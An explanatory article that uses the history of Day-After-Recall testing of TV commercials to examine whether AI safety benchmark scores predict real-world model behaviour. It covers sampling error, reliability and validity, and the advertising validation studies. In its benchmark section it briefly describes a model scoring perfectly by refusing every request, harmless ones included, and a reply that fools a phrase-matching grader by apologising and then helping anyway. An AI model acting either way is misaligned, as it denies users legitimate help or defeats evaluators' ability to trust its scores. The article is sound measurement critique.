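# Do AI safety benchmarks predict real-world outcomes? The lesson of Day-After-Recall in advertising

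## What was Day-After-Recall, and what does an AI safety benchmark have in common with it?

Day-After-Recall (DAR) is a method of testing television commercials. Interviewers telephone people about a day after a commercial airs, and the commercial's score is the share of its viewers who can describe it. The American research firm Burke introduced its version in the early 1950s, and for decades large advertisers used the score to help decide which commercials to run. They wanted to know how much a commercial would sell, but sales data took months to collect and depended on much besides the commercial, so they used recall instead. The usual account is that recall did not predict sales, though the evidence supports this only in part.

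An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, that developers and outside researchers use to judge how safely an AI model behaves. Many of these benchmarks test language models, the systems behind chatbots. The result is usually a percentage, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. The outcomes that matter are how the model behaves in public use and what people do with its help. Those are slow and expensive to observe, and waiting for them is sometimes dangerous.

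A proxy is a cheap, early measure used in place of an outcome measure, which is the real-world quantity of interest, such as a brand's sales or the rate of harmful model behaviour after release. Recall scores and benchmark scores are both proxies, and advertisers have had far longer to find out how well theirs predict outcomes.

### How a Day-After-Recall test worked

In advertising, a copy test is any pre-test of an advertisement's content, or "copy", on a sample of viewers. Burke's copy test changed little in thirty years, and *Advertising in the Broadcast and Cable Media* (Heighton and Cunningham, 1984) describes its steps. The client supplied a finished commercial, and Burke bought time for it on local stations, typically in three cities. Viewers saw it at home during an ordinary programme, with no warning that anyone would ask them about it.

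The next morning, interviewers began calling numbers drawn at random from telephone books. They interviewed housewives first, finishing by about four in the afternoon, and then moved on to men, working women, teenagers or children if the client needed them. They stopped when they had found roughly 200 people who had watched the programme.

After establishing that someone had watched, the interviewer asked whether they had seen a commercial for a type of product, such as laundry starch. The interviewer asked viewers who said yes to name the brand, and gave the brand name to viewers who needed a second cue. A yes at this stage counted only as "claimed recall", and Burke gave it little weight, because people might be thinking of a rival's commercial or trying to please the interviewer. The viewer therefore had to describe something from the commercial, for example that the starch was good for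 clothes and made ironing easier. Burke's staff sorted these answers into sales messages and details of the story or picture, and counted anyone who correctly supplied either kind as a recaller.

The industry never settled on one name for this last step. Burke called its headline figure "related recall". At another firm, in New York, Morais distinguished two kinds of recall in *By the numbers: ad recall trends over under sideways down*. "Related" was for viewers who could repeat only a generic claim that any brand in the category might make, and "proven" was for those who described specific sights or sounds or a sales point unique to the commercial. In that firm's test, which recruited viewers beforehand, 30-second commercials from 1992 to 2005 averaged 22.5 percent on the looser count and 21.5 percent on the stricter one, so the choice of definition barely changed the average.

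The choice of denominator affected the score more. Burke divided the number of people who recalled the commercial by the "commercial audience", the people who confirmed they were watching when it aired. This left out anyone who had gone to the refrigerator during the break. The commercial audience was usually between 66 and 78 percent of the programme's viewers.

### Reading a score

Heighton and Cunningham gave an example of the quick report that a Burke client might receive. The interviewers had reached 209 viewers of the programme. Of these, 166 were in the commercial audience, and 46 of those 166 gave related recall, for a score of 28 percent. The commercial therefore looked better than Burke's norm of 24 percent, an average over more than 2,500 commercials that had barely moved for years.

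Whether it was better is less clear. Another 166 viewers would have given a somewhat different answer, and the usual margin of error shows how different. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the margin at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.277 × 0.723 / 166) ≈ 0.068

or about seven percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 21 to 35 percent, and the norm of 24 falls well inside that range. A perfectly average commercial would reach 46 recallers out of 166 about one time in seven by luck alone. Two commercials tested on samples of this size would have to differ by more than nine points before chance became an unlikely explanation. All this assumes a simple random sample, too. Burke's viewers came from a few cities and had watched one programme on one evening, so the real uncertainty was probably larger.

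Larger gaps between scores were more informative. Burke's scores ran from 2 percent to 72 percent, and Heighton and Cunningham reprinted a disguised report on a commercial for "Mrs. Jones' Mustard" that scored 13. With an audience of similar size, the margin of error would be about five points, so luck is unlikely to explain a shortfall of eleven. DAR could pick out a commercial that almost nobody remembered, but it was a poor way to choose between two ordinary ones.

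The meaning of a score also depended heavily on the norm. In the first example, a firm that used everyone who had watched the programme as its base would have reported a lower score, because the 46 recallers made up only 22 percent of that audience. A score made sense only in comparison with others that the same firm had calculated in the same way.

### Why advertisers relied on it

Recall was appealing because it required evidence that people remembered an advertisement. An older method, recognition, showed people an advertisement and asked whether they had seen it before, and they could say yes even if they hadn't. *Schools of Advertising Research*, a survey of the trade's methods, notes that recall also had "face validity", because it seems reasonable that a message must stay in memory to influence a later purchase. Advertisers took a high score as a sign that a commercial could "break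 through" and fix the brand's message in long-term memory. According to the Marketing Dictionary's *Copy Testing* entry, DAR was the predominant copy test of the 1950s and 1960s, and it became a staple of research once Procter and Gamble, the household-goods company, adopted it.

It was also fast. Burke could telephone a headline score to the client the day after the interviews and deliver the full report in two or three weeks. The direct alternative was a sales experiment such as a split-cable test, in which researchers send different commercials to matched households in one market and record what those households buy. AdTel, a Burke subsidiary, ran such tests on a dual-cable system that divided a town into a checkerboard of small groups of homes. An engineer could insert a test commercial on one cable and leave the other as a control, while about 1,000 households at a time kept weekly diaries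 of their purchases. Supermarket scanners later replaced the diaries in some towns. These tests came much closer to measuring what advertisers cared about. But the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, proposed the method only in 1967, well over a decade after DAR began, and *The History of Copytesting* describes it as too expensive and slow for most copy-testing needs. Recall testing was cheaper, but Heighton and Cunningham noted that expense still confined most commercial testing to relatively large advertisers.

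A single score with a norm beside it also helped managers defend their decisions, whether or not it predicted anything. *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project*, by Haley and Baldinger, describes a brand manager choosing between two commercials, each with a copy-test score. Senior management could question a manager who ran the lower-scoring one if sales then fell, but the research would support a manager who ran the higher-scoring one whatever happened. Haley and Baldinger wrote that higher-scoring commercials therefore usually went on the air, even when the gap was narrow. Since the margin of error between two DAR scores was nine points, some of those choices must have rested on chance.

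Advertisers kept relying on recall tests. Mehta and Purvis wrote in *Reconsidering Recall and Emotion in Advertising* that many people had once used recall as their only indicator of whether an advertisement worked. They worked at Gallup & Robinson, which sold recall tests, and they defended the measure. Kastenholz, Young and Kerr reported in *Does Day-After Recall Testing Produce Vanilla Advertising?* that day-after recall still had the largest market share among American pre-tests of whether a television commercial gets viewers' attention, although creative directors had complained for years that its results made no sense to them.

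### Persuasion measures

The main alternative to recall, the persuasion measure, also dates from the early 1950s. It is a copy test that scores how far an advertisement shifts brand choice, purchase intent or brand rating. Horace Schwerin, a market researcher, invited people to a theatre and asked which brands they would choose in several product categories. He then showed them a set of commercials and asked them to choose again.

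Pechmann and Andrews's *Copy test methods to pretest advertisements* describes the version sold by ARS, the firm that later bought Schwerin's company. ARS recruited between 400 and 1,000 people across four cities, supposedly to give their opinion of a television pilot. On arrival, they filled in lists of brands, marking the one they would most like to win in each category, and a raffle gave some of them the products they had picked. They watched the programme, with the test commercial among others, and then filled in the same lists for a second raffle. The raw score is the percentage who chose the advertised brand afterwards minus the percentage who chose it before.

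Suppose 400 people take part, and 40 of them pick a certain toothpaste beforehand and 60 pick it afterwards. The share has risen from 10 to 15 percent, so the score is 5. This is a net figure. If 32 people switched to the toothpaste and 12 switched away from it, the margin of error is a little over three points. Real shifts were often about as small as the 5 points in this example. ASI, a Los Angeles firm that ran a similar test with door prizes, told Heighton and Cunningham that usually only 4 or 5 percent of an audience changed brands. A persuasion test therefore needs a large audience to detect an ordinary effect, just as a recall test does.

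Asking the same people twice may influence their second answer. Tele-Research, another Los Angeles firm, avoided this with a control group. Its interviewers stopped 600 shoppers outside a store and took half of them into a trailer to watch commercials. Everyone received the same discount coupons, and the firm counted how many each group redeemed that day.

Persuasion measures are closer to a purchase than recall is, and Procter and Gamble eventually adopted the ARS score as its standard. But they are still proxies, because a person in a theatre who ticks a box for a free bag of groceries has not spent any money. The prizes also have to be cheap, so the method cannot be used for cars. ARS corrected its raw scores for each brand's market share with a secret formula, so outsiders could not fully check its results.

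### Ogilvy's objections

The best-known attack on recall testing came from David Ogilvy, the founder of one of the largest agencies. In *Ogilvy on Advertising*, he reported that researchers agreed recall testing was "for the birds" but most advertisers insisted on it anyway, and he could not work out why. He gave four reasons for rejecting it.

He wrote that nobody had been able to show a relationship between recall and sales. Settling whether one exists requires sales data.

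Ogilvy also held that the commercials people remember are not always the ones that persuade them. Some commercials score about average on recall but below average on changing which brand viewers prefer, and commercials with celebrities tend to score well on recall and badly on brand preference. Heighton and Cunningham relayed a similar observation from the staff of McCollum/Spielman, a firm that measured both. An unusual visual device could bring a commercial high awareness while its selling story had little effect, and some dull commercials contained a strong selling message. Ogilvy took such cases as a reason to prefer tests of brand preference. That conclusion holds only if brand preference predicts sales better than recall does, which also needs evidence.

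The third objection was that a copywriter could cheat. Ogilvy quoted his partner David Scott, who said that whenever he wanted a high recall score he had only to show "a gorilla in a jock strap". This could work because Burke counted viewers as recallers if they described either a sales message or something in the picture. But viewers also had to connect the picture with the right product. Burke's analysts suspected that the mustard commercial had failed because the children in it drew attention away from the jar. Viewers who remembered the children but not the mustard added nothing to the score. A copywriter could presumably have avoided this problem by showing the gorilla with the product. The objection matters beyond advertising because it concerns what happens to a measure once the people being judged by it know how it works. A high recall score might have been a fair sign of a good commercial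 only when the writer wasn't aiming for one.

Finally, Ogilvy doubted that recall tests measure recall. He believed that they measure a viewer's ability to put a memory into words. *Recognition Versus Recall as Measures of Television Commercial Forgetting*, by Singh, Rothschild and Churchill, gives him some support. They pointed out that recall requires a person to describe something absent, whereas recognition only requires picking it out, so a recall test can miss memories that exist. They showed commercials to 205 students and tested them one, three or six weeks later, first asking them to recall what had been advertised and then having them pick each item from nine alternatives. Recall and recognition scores were only loosely correlated, at 0.52 for product categories and 0.24 for brand names, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, the students had no cues in the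 recall test, whereas Burke's viewers did. Singh and colleagues thought that cues would have brought the scores closer together, so Ogilvy's objection is weaker against DAR than against the test in the experiment.

### How a safety benchmark produces its score

An AI safety benchmark uses a similar procedure. Its designers write or collect a set of prompts, many of which a model should refuse, such as requests for help making a weapon or harassing a named person. They run the model on every prompt, and a grader labels each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. The grader may be a person, another AI model, or a simple program that looks for typical refusal phrases. The score is either the share of replies labeled acceptable or the share labeled unacceptable.

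A hypothetical benchmark contains 200 harmful requests. A model declines 184 of them and gives real help with the other 16, and the grader labels every reply correctly. The model scores 92 percent. If a competing model scores 89 percent, the first will look safer in any table that ranks the two.

Most safety benchmarks produce a figure of this type. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of replies that passed or failed. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, refused 97.8 percent of the prompts about self-harm in the AIR 2024 benchmark and 80.6 percent of those about violence and extremism.

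The benchmark resembles DAR in more than its use of a percentage. Both methods take a sample, collect responses, apply a rule about what counts, and compare the result with earlier results. Both are quick enough to use before launch. In both, a response can satisfy the rule without showing what the test is meant to measure. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones such as help with a tax form, would score 100 percent on the 200 prompts and be useless. A grader that looks only for apologetic phrases would pass a reply that apologised and then gave the instructions anyway.

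Chance affects benchmark scores, as it did Day-After-Recall scores, but benchmark users tend to give it less attention. A score of 92 percent on 200 prompts has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so a lead of 92 to 89 is weak evidence that one model is safer. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks typically report a single figure with no margin of error.

Day-After-Recall had a sounder sampling method than a typical AI safety benchmark. In the 1950s, Burke drew its viewers at random from the telephone books of real cities, so its margin of error described roughly how far the score might be from the figure for all viewers there. The designers of a typical benchmark choose its prompts, often because they are clear examples of a known danger, rather than drawing them at random from the requests that people will send. A margin of four points therefore describes how the score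 might change with another 200 prompts of the same sort, not how the model will respond to what users type. For this reason, Yu and colleagues object to calling such figures the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. They argue that a benchmark measures resistance to particular prompts, but its users often report the result as though it measured safety in general.

### Reliability and validity

Ogilvy's objections mix several complaints that researchers on measurement keep apart, and all of them apply to benchmarks as well.

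Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when someone repeats it. Pechmann and Andrews cite a reliability of 0.93 for the ARS persuasion score, meaning that when the firm tested the same commercials twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93. The equivalent check for a benchmark is to run the same model again, or have another grader score the same replies, and see whether the score stays about the same. Reliability limits how well a measure can predict anything else. If a measure's reliability is 0.49, its correlation with any outcome should not exceed about 0.7, the square root of 0.49. But even a highly reliable measure can be useless for prediction, as a commercial's length in seconds would be for choosing a campaign.

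Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality it is named after. Ogilvy's doubt that recall tests measure recall is a doubt about construct validity, and the grader that counts an apology as a refusal has the same problem. Researchers usually examine construct validity by asking how a true measure of the quality should behave. A measure of memory, for instance, should fall over time. In the mid-1950s the Advertising Research Foundation found that recall scores for magazine advertisements dropped over two weeks while recognition scores stayed level, and some researchers concluded that recognition tests were not measuring memory. Singh and colleagues later found that recognition scores also fall over time if the test is hard enough, so the yes-or-no questions in the earlier tests may have been too easy. A benchmark that claims to measure "harmlessness" can be examined in the same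 way. A more harmless model should give less help with dangerous requests however the user words them, so a score that changes substantially with the wording is measuring something narrower.

Predictive validity is how well scores taken now forecast an outcome measured later. The outcome is sales for a copy test, and for a benchmark it might be how often a released model helps with something dangerous, or how much harm people then do with that help. Validating a proxy means checking its scores against the outcome measure, on cases that weren't used to build the proxy. A test can have construct validity but lack predictive validity. DAR might measure memory very well, but memory might have little to do with which detergent people buy. Similarly, a benchmark might measure refusals accurately while most of the harm after release comes from requests that no benchmark contains, or from replies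 that look innocent individually.

The advertising trade accepted these standards in principle. In 1982, about thirty years after DAR was introduced, 21 leading American agencies published PACT, a statement of what makes a good copy test. It required evidence of reliability and validity. It also called for several measurements, on the ground that a single one is generally inadequate to judge an advertisement. Clients and researchers were to agree before each test on how they would use the results.

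A measure that does not predict the outcome may still show what to fix. Burke's report on the mustard commercial listed likely faults: the jingle was hard to make out, and the brand name was on screen only briefly. The client could fix both without knowing how recall related to sales. The 16 failed prompts in the made-up benchmark would likewise give a developer particular replies to correct. But advertisers paid for DAR mainly to choose between commercials, and AI developers cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model is safe enough to release. For those uses, the score has to rise and fall with the outcome, which is sales for a commercial and what happens after release for a model.

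## Did recall fail to predict sales, and did persuasion succeed?

The Marketing Dictionary gives a version of the usual account in its entry on copy testing. In this version, validation studies from the 1970s to the 1990s found no link between recall scores and sales, so the industry turned to persuasion measures, which did predict sales.

The dictionary entry cites six works to support its claim that recall was not linked to sales. Margaret Henderson Blair wrote or co-wrote five of them, and from 1974 she was president of the firm that sold the ARS persuasion test. The dictionary is published by the Marketing Accountability Standards Board, an industry body whose members include MSW Research, the test's later owner. The entry's account may still be right, but much of the evidence for it comes from one seller, and many of the other studies in the dispute were also by people with a product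 to defend.

### The case against recall

Harold Ross, of the copy-testing firm Mapes & Ross, compared recall and persuasion measures in a 1982 article, "Recall vs. Persuasion: An Answer". According to the Marketing Dictionary, he found that persuasion predicted sales better. That would be enough to choose persuasion over recall, but it doesn't show that recall failed to predict sales.

Lawrence Gibson criticized recall more broadly in his 1983 review "Not Recall", which dealt mainly with Burke's test. Marci and Schulman, in *Measuring the Impact of Contextual Advertising In Television*, say the review cast doubt on the test's reliability, validity and underlying theory. Larger samples could have made DAR more reliable, but they would not have helped it predict sales if remembering a commercial has little to do with buying the product.

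Some researchers had doubted recall much earlier. In the 1960s William Wells, who worked at Rutgers University and the agency Benton & Bowles, recommended it only for finding out how meaningful a message was and how well the brand name registered. He wrote in *Recognition, Recall, and Rating Scales* that advertisers who wanted to predict sales should just ask people to rate the advertisement. But he also said that researchers could hardly ever measure an individual advertisement's effect on sales, so they could rarely check his advice against sales.

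The best evidence that "no link" is too strong comes from a competitor, the ARS Group. Two of its executives, Blair and Kuse, wrote *Better Practices in Advertising Can Change a Cost of Doing Business* (2004), one of the works that the dictionary cites. In an appendix, they reported a statistically significant correlation of 0.31 between related recall and market results. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in market results that goes along with variation in recall, about 10 percent. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the better-remembered of two commercials would also do better in the market about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

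Blair and Kuse added that once an advertiser had a persuasion score, recall did not improve the prediction of sales. In their view, the persuasion score already captured whatever makes a memorable commercial sell. They were therefore arguing that recall was redundant, which is weaker than the dictionary's claim and depends on how good the persuasion measure was.

### The seller's own figures for persuasion

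Blair and Kuse compared the ARS persuasion scores of 332 advertisements with the change in each brand's market share between the four weeks before the advertisement aired and the four weeks after. The correlation was 0.71. Over a full quarter, with 285 cases, it was 0.72. On the same assumptions as before, with a correlation of this size, the higher-scoring of two advertisements would be the better one about 75 percent of the time. The amount of advertising correlated much more weakly with the change in market share, at 0.25 in the 62 cases where the firm had the data.

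Of the advertisements that scored below 2, 47 percent held or raised the brand's share, and the average change was a loss of 0.2 percentage points. All 29 that scored 12 or more held or raised the brand's share, with an average gain of 5.4 percentage points.

The firm supported these figures with case histories. Campbell's aired a commercial for its Prego spaghetti sauce that scored 5.8, and the brand gained nearly 2 points of market share. Campbell's then changed its message to emphasise the sauce's thickness. The new commercial scored 10.0, and Prego's share rose by 4.5 points when it aired. Over five years Prego grew while its rival Ragu shrank, although Ragu advertised more and charged less. The published cases may be unrepresentative, because a client whose high-scoring commercial had failed would have had little reason to let the firm publish the case.

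The correlation depends heavily on a few exceptional commercials. The 29 in the top group account for roughly 70 percent of the variation between the average results of the firm's seven score groups. Most commercials scored well below that group. Of the 10,000 or more that the firm had tested most recently, 54 percent scored below 4, and in that range the average change in share ran only from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.5. The ARS score could apparently identify an outstanding commercial, but like DAR it was much less useful for choosing between two ordinary ones.

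The 332 cases also cover many brands, some of them new. A new brand has few existing buyers, so it may win over many people in a theatre and also gain a lot of share in the shops, whatever the quality of its commercial. That would raise the correlation without helping a manager choose between two commercials for the same brand. The firm's correction for market share may have removed some of this effect, but the firm kept the formula secret.

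The firm also chose which cases to publish. Its database contained market results for more than 2,000 advertisements, and the published chart shows 332. In their work on television advertising, Shapiro and colleagues argue that this field is especially prone to publication bias because the effects of advertising tend to be small. Many honest studies of small effects find nothing, and authors and journals tend not to publish them. A company that sells the measure has an additional reason to withhold such results.

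The firm's record has since grown. Findley, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness and Efficiency of TV's Brand-Building Power*, wrote that the score explains more than half of the variation in share changes within a quarter, and 65 percent after allowing for the amount of advertising. One of the four authors worked for MSW Research and another for the board that publishes the dictionary. Advertisements that scored from 7 to 11.9 gained 1.9 share points on average in the 2004 figures, but only 0.8 in the 2020 table. The firm may have rescaled the score, or the relation may have weakened. In either case, an advertiser relying on the 2004 figures would have expected more than twice the gain shown in the 2020 table.

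### The Advertising Research Foundation's experiment

The Advertising Research Foundation tried to settle the question without depending on any one firm's records. In 1977 Ted Dunn told its annual conference that the industry's files probably contained the answer, but that each researcher could see only a small part of them. A committee spent three years looking for usable cases. Haley and Baldinger recount that companies kept many cases confidential, that a few companies and brands accounted for most of the rest, and that some cases showed no difference in sales for a copy test to predict.

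The committee decided to run an experiment instead. A complete design would have needed 6,480 test conditions and cost about $2 billion. The committee cut this to six methods and a budget of about $750,000, but by late 1984 it was clear that the foundation could not raise even that. Copy-testing firms then agreed to run half of the methods at their own expense. The foundation promised to keep the firms' identities secret, and the firms promised not to advertise their results. These terms removed much of the commercial reward for a favourable finding and kept advertisers from learning which firm's test had done well.

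To save more money, the committee reversed the usual order. It first looked for split-cable tests in which one of two commercials for the same brand had clearly outsold the other, then had both commercials copy-tested in nearby markets where nobody had seen them. The commercials could not have aired before the split-cable test, the brand could run no others during it, and at least six months of sales data had to exist. The committee wanted ten pairs and by 1989 had found five, all for established brands of packaged goods. The winning commercials had outsold the losing ones by 8 to 41 percent.

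Researchers tested every pair with six methods, interviewing 400 to 500 people for each pair in each method, or 12,000 to 15,000 in total. In three of the methods, viewers saw the commercials on the air. In the other three, interviewers recruited people in shopping centres and showed them a ten-minute programme with a single break of three commercials. In one of these off-air methods, interviewers asked about brands before and after the programme. In another, they asked only afterwards, and in the third, they showed the commercial a second time before asking the main questions.

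Haley and Baldinger scored each question in two ways. The simpler score was directional accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the commercial that sold more also got the higher result, however narrow the gap. A useless question would score 50 percent. Average liking for the commercial was right 87 percent of the time, and so was the share of viewers who could name the brand when the interviewer mentioned only the product category. An overall rating of the brand scored 84 percent. The stricter score counted a success only if the gap was also statistically significant at the 80 percent level, and by their estimate a useless question would score 20 percent.

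| Question put to viewers after the commercial | Picked the winner by a significant margin |
|---|---|
| How much they liked the commercial (average) | 60% |
| Name the brand, given only the product category | 47% |
| Whether it was one of the best commercials seen lately | 40% |
| Overall rating of the brand (average) | 37% |
| First brand that comes to mind in the category | 33% |
| Related recall, after a full set of cues | 22% |
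| Brand they were most likely to buy | 13% |
| Division of points among competing brands ("constant sum") | 7% |
| Whether they would definitely buy the brand | 5% |

Quirk's, a market-research trade magazine, called the project a milestone. The finding about liking surprised almost everyone, because researchers had long assumed that ads were meant to sell and that it hardly mattered whether people enjoyed them.

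The results contradict both parts of the usual account, since a recall question ranked near the top and several questions about buying ranked at the bottom. But neither result applies neatly to the tests that firms were selling. The successful recall question asked people to name a brand shortly after they had watched the programme. DAR asked people a day later to describe something in the commercial, and the closest equivalent in the table, related recall after a full set of cues, did hardly better than chance. DAR was also an on-air test, and Haley and Baldinger drew no firm conclusion about those. Off-air tests had predicted sales better, but they had the advantage of being run close to the towns that supplied the sales figures.

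Whether persuasion succeeded depended on how it was defined. The foundation counted anything that makes people more favourable towards a brand as persuasion, so the overall brand rating qualified, and it was a fairly good measure. The ARS test measures a change in the brand people choose. The project's nearest equivalent was the change in the brand people said they were most likely to buy, which picked the winner by a significant margin only 14 percent of the time. That figure comes from very few comparisons, and the measure involved no prizes, so the result does not refute the ARS record, but it does not support it either.

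### What five pairs could settle

The percentages are less reliable than they look because they count the same five pairs of commercials repeatedly. The 87 percent for liking means 13 correct answers out of 15, from three methods that each tested the same five pairs. If one commercial sold well for an unrelated reason, such as suiting the towns where it ran, all three methods would have been right or wrong about it together. Thousands of interviews made each commercial's score precise, but there were still only five pairs to compare.

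With five pairs, a question that has nothing to do with sales will pick every winner one time in 32. Haley and Baldinger offered that figure as some reassurance about their small sample, but acknowledged that trying many questions makes a lucky success more likely. The project tried about 35 measures. If all of them had been worthless and independent, the chance of at least one perfect record would have been about two in three. The measures overlapped, so the true figure is different, but a good score for the best of them is much weaker evidence than the same score for a measure chosen in advance.

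With only five pairs, a useful measure could also easily look like a poor one. A question that is right about 70 percent of the time would be very useful to an advertiser, yet it would get three or fewer of the five pairs right nearly half the time. For this reason Haley and Baldinger insisted that nobody could reject any measure based on their study. They did conclude that "copy testing works", but they had deliberately left out commercials with similar sales. Their experiment could therefore show whether a test detects a large difference in sales, but not how often it would indicate a winner when two commercials sell equally well, which is probably the more common situation.

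Rossiter and Eagleson (1994), in *Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project*, reanalyzed the same data using a stricter standard. They kept a measure only if 90 percent of its predictions were correct and it did significantly better than chance at the 10 percent level. Most of the 35 measures failed, and they concluded that advertisers could reject those for general use. Only about half of the measures that passed had to do with liking, so they thought the project had overstated liking's importance. They disagreed with Haley and Baldinger partly about what rejecting a measure means. A measure that is right 70 percent of the time would meet Haley and Baldinger's requirement that it might have some value, but not Rossiter and Eagleson's requirement that an advertiser could rely on it.

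Rossiter and Eagleson also wrote that tests after the project suggested that liking fails as a general measure, and that a before-and-after persuasion measure looked more promising. In support of liking, Haley and Baldinger had mentioned another research company, Viewfacts, which reported that it predicted the sales from another five pairs of commercials, for Time magazine subscriptions.

The foundation's project compared groups of people, so the viewers who liked a commercial were not necessarily the people who bought the product. A later experiment instead followed individuals through copy tests and then simulated campaigns for four new brands. How much a person liked an advertisement predicted their attitude to the brand during the copy test but not after the campaign. This weakens the idea that liking an advertisement causes people to buy, although attitude to a brand is only a proxy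 for sales.

### The split-cable tests

Lodish and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *How TV-Advertising Works* (1995), analysing 389 split-cable tests run on a system called BehaviorScan. They found no strong relationship between sales and standard copy-test scores for either recall or persuasion. The Marketing Dictionary cites the study as evidence against recall but omits the same finding for persuasion.

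The study has its own limits. The advertisers, agencies and networks that had paid for the BehaviorScan tests supplied the copy-test scores through questionnaires, which covered 140 of the tests, so the comparison with recall and persuasion presumably rests on 140 tests or fewer. Many of the 389 tests varied the amount of advertising rather than the commercial, and a good commercial may add little to sales if the brand was already showing it often enough. The lack of a strong relationship is consistent with a weak one, such as the 0.31 that Blair and Kuse later reported for recall, but is harder to reconcile with their 0.71 for persuasion.

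In 1996 Blair and John Philip Jones, who had developed his own measure of short-term advertising effects, published an article disputing the result and accusing the study of "poor data hygiene". They argued that advertisers with the right measurement tools could identify effective advertising before it aired. In *J.P. Jones and M.H. Blair on Measuring Advertising Effects*, Lodish (1997) defended the study's data collection and denied that it supported that claim. He also compared Jones's measure with BehaviorScan results for the same campaigns and found little association between them.

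Both sides had commercial connections. Blair's company sold one of the tools in question. The split-cable data came from Information Resources Inc., whose business was selling sales experiments. Such experiments are easier to sell to advertisers who distrust copy tests. Still, the sales data in the 1995 study are closer to the outcome that matters, and the study covered many advertisers instead of one firm's clients.

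Hu, Lodish and Krieger examined newer split-cable experiments fifteen years later in *An Analysis of Real World TV Advertising Tests*, but did not retest the copy-test finding. They called their work a partial update because they lacked the resources to repeat the detailed survey of each advertisement.

Indirect evidence also suggests that copy-test scores and sales respond to different things. In 1986, Stewart and Furse looked for creative devices, such as a demonstration or a joke, that went with high copy-test scores. Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2016 with 312 television advertisements, using short-term sales instead of copy-test scores. According to the abstract in *Research on Advertising Research*, a collection of summaries for the trade, many of the devices that worked best or worst differed from those in the 1986 study. The switch to sales may not be the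 only reason, because thirty years had passed and the new advertisements came from several countries.

### The evidence for recall

Recall has a better record with new products. In *What New-Product Marketers Should Know about Related Recall*, Willke reported that his company, the BASES Group, spent ten years building large databases to compare copy-test scores with the sales of new brands. It found that several copy-test measures, particularly related recall, were valid predictors. People cannot decide to buy a brand they have never heard of, and Willke held that recall mattered because it helped create awareness. But most shoppers already know an established brand of detergent, so remembering another commercial for it may change very little.

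*Advertising testing measuring recall and persuasion* (Schweiker, 1987) described a new copy test from the Burke group in Europe that drew on both Burke's day-after-recall (DAR) tests and its BASES forecasting model. So at that time, the company that sold DAR also had the model that used recall to forecast sales, which gave it a stake in whether recall predicted sales. But a forecasting business also has some incentive to be accurate, since its clients eventually find out how much they sold.

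In *Validation of copy*, Olson also used new products to test DAR and another copy-testing procedure, partly because such procedures are considerably easier to validate on new products than on established brands. He measured how many consumers tried each product, correcting for advertising spending, promotion and price. A new brand starts with no sales, so its first purchases are easier to trace to the launch campaign than a small rise in the sales of a familiar brand. The Foundation's five pairs included no new products, so its results are not evidence against recall for new products, where there is the clearest reason to expect it to work.

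Recall's defenders also argued that the old criticisms no longer applied. In 1994 Joel Dubow answered Gibson in "Recall Revisited: Recall Redux". According to Marci and Schulman, he claimed that more modern approaches had improved on the test. The *Journal of Advertising Research* followed his article with replies from Gibson and from Ross, who had announced "an answer" twelve years earlier. The same issue contained Rossiter and Eagleson's reanalysis and an article co-written by Blair, according to the bibliographic index Dialnet.

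Ten years later, Mehta and Purvis, of Gallup & Robinson, wrote that several independent validation studies had shown that recall helps to identify commercials with better business results. Like the ARS Group, they found that the evidence favoured their own company's product.

### Whether one measure can be enough

The 1982 PACT statement called for several measurements because viewers must take in an advertisement's message, understand it and then respond to it. A commercial can fail at any of these stages, and recall, comprehension and persuasion each cover only part of the process. On this view, no one should have expected either recall or persuasion alone to predict sales.

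Haley and Baldinger's results support the principle less strongly than they thought. They took the best measure of each type and multiplied the scores together in pairs, as some large advertisers already did with recall and persuasion. The most successful pairs, including recall multiplied by persuasion, identified the right commercial in 14 of 15 comparisons. But one question, whether the commercial was among the best that people had seen recently, also did so on its own in 14 of 15.

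They also combined several questions into a statistical formula. With five questions, it correctly sorted 93 percent of the cases into winners and losers, compared with 73 percent for brand recall alone. But the formula had been fitted to those same ten commercials, and adding questions nearly always improves the fit to the data used to build a formula. Testing whether it could predict winners would have required new commercials.

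The argument for using several measures is therefore stronger in theory than in the project's data. It also suits firms that sell several, such as Ipsos-ASI, which described itself as the leading provider of related recall. In *Copy Testing Under the Gun?*, written in about 2003, the company replied to the common criticism that recall did not relate to sales, "Quite frankly, this is true." It added that no other single measure, including persuasion, predicted sales either. It still recommended recall as part of a broader test, arguing that an advertisement has little chance of working if viewers ignore it or don't know which brand it is for.

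The first half of that statement deserves more weight than the second, because a company has no obvious reason to invent a weakness in its own main product but does have a reason to say that its competitors' products are no better. Using several measures also creates a practical problem, since a manager with six scores can usually find one that favours the commercial they already prefer. PACT's rule that people agree beforehand how the results will be used would prevent this, if people follow it.

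### When recall became the outcome

More than thirty years after "Not Recall", Armstrong, Du and colleagues (2016) used DAR as the standard for judging other tests. *Predictive Validity of Evidence-Based Persuasion Principles* tested which method could best identify the advertisement with the higher day-after recall score in each of 96 pairs of print advertisements. Both advertisements in a pair were for the same product and brand, and Gallup & Robinson supplied the scores.

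Their own method was a checklist of 195 principles drawn from earlier research on persuasion. Five trained raters judged how well each advertisement followed the principles, and their ratings identified the better-remembered advertisement 74.5 percent of the time. People with some experience of advertising were right 55 percent of the time. A copy test, which asked people how likely they would be to look into the product, consider it or buy it, was right 57 percent of the time.

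That last comparison is weak evidence about copy tests. The questions were about buying, but the researchers scored the answers against recall. If purchase intentions predicted sales perfectly and recall did not, the copy test would still have scored badly here. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that recall was only a proxy. They cited an earlier correlation of 0.52 between recall and intentions to buy, and calculated from it that accuracy in their study should reach at most about 76 percent. The checklist came within two percentage points of that limit. Either it predicted purchase intentions almost perfectly or, as seems far more likely, it partly measured what makes an advertisement memorable.

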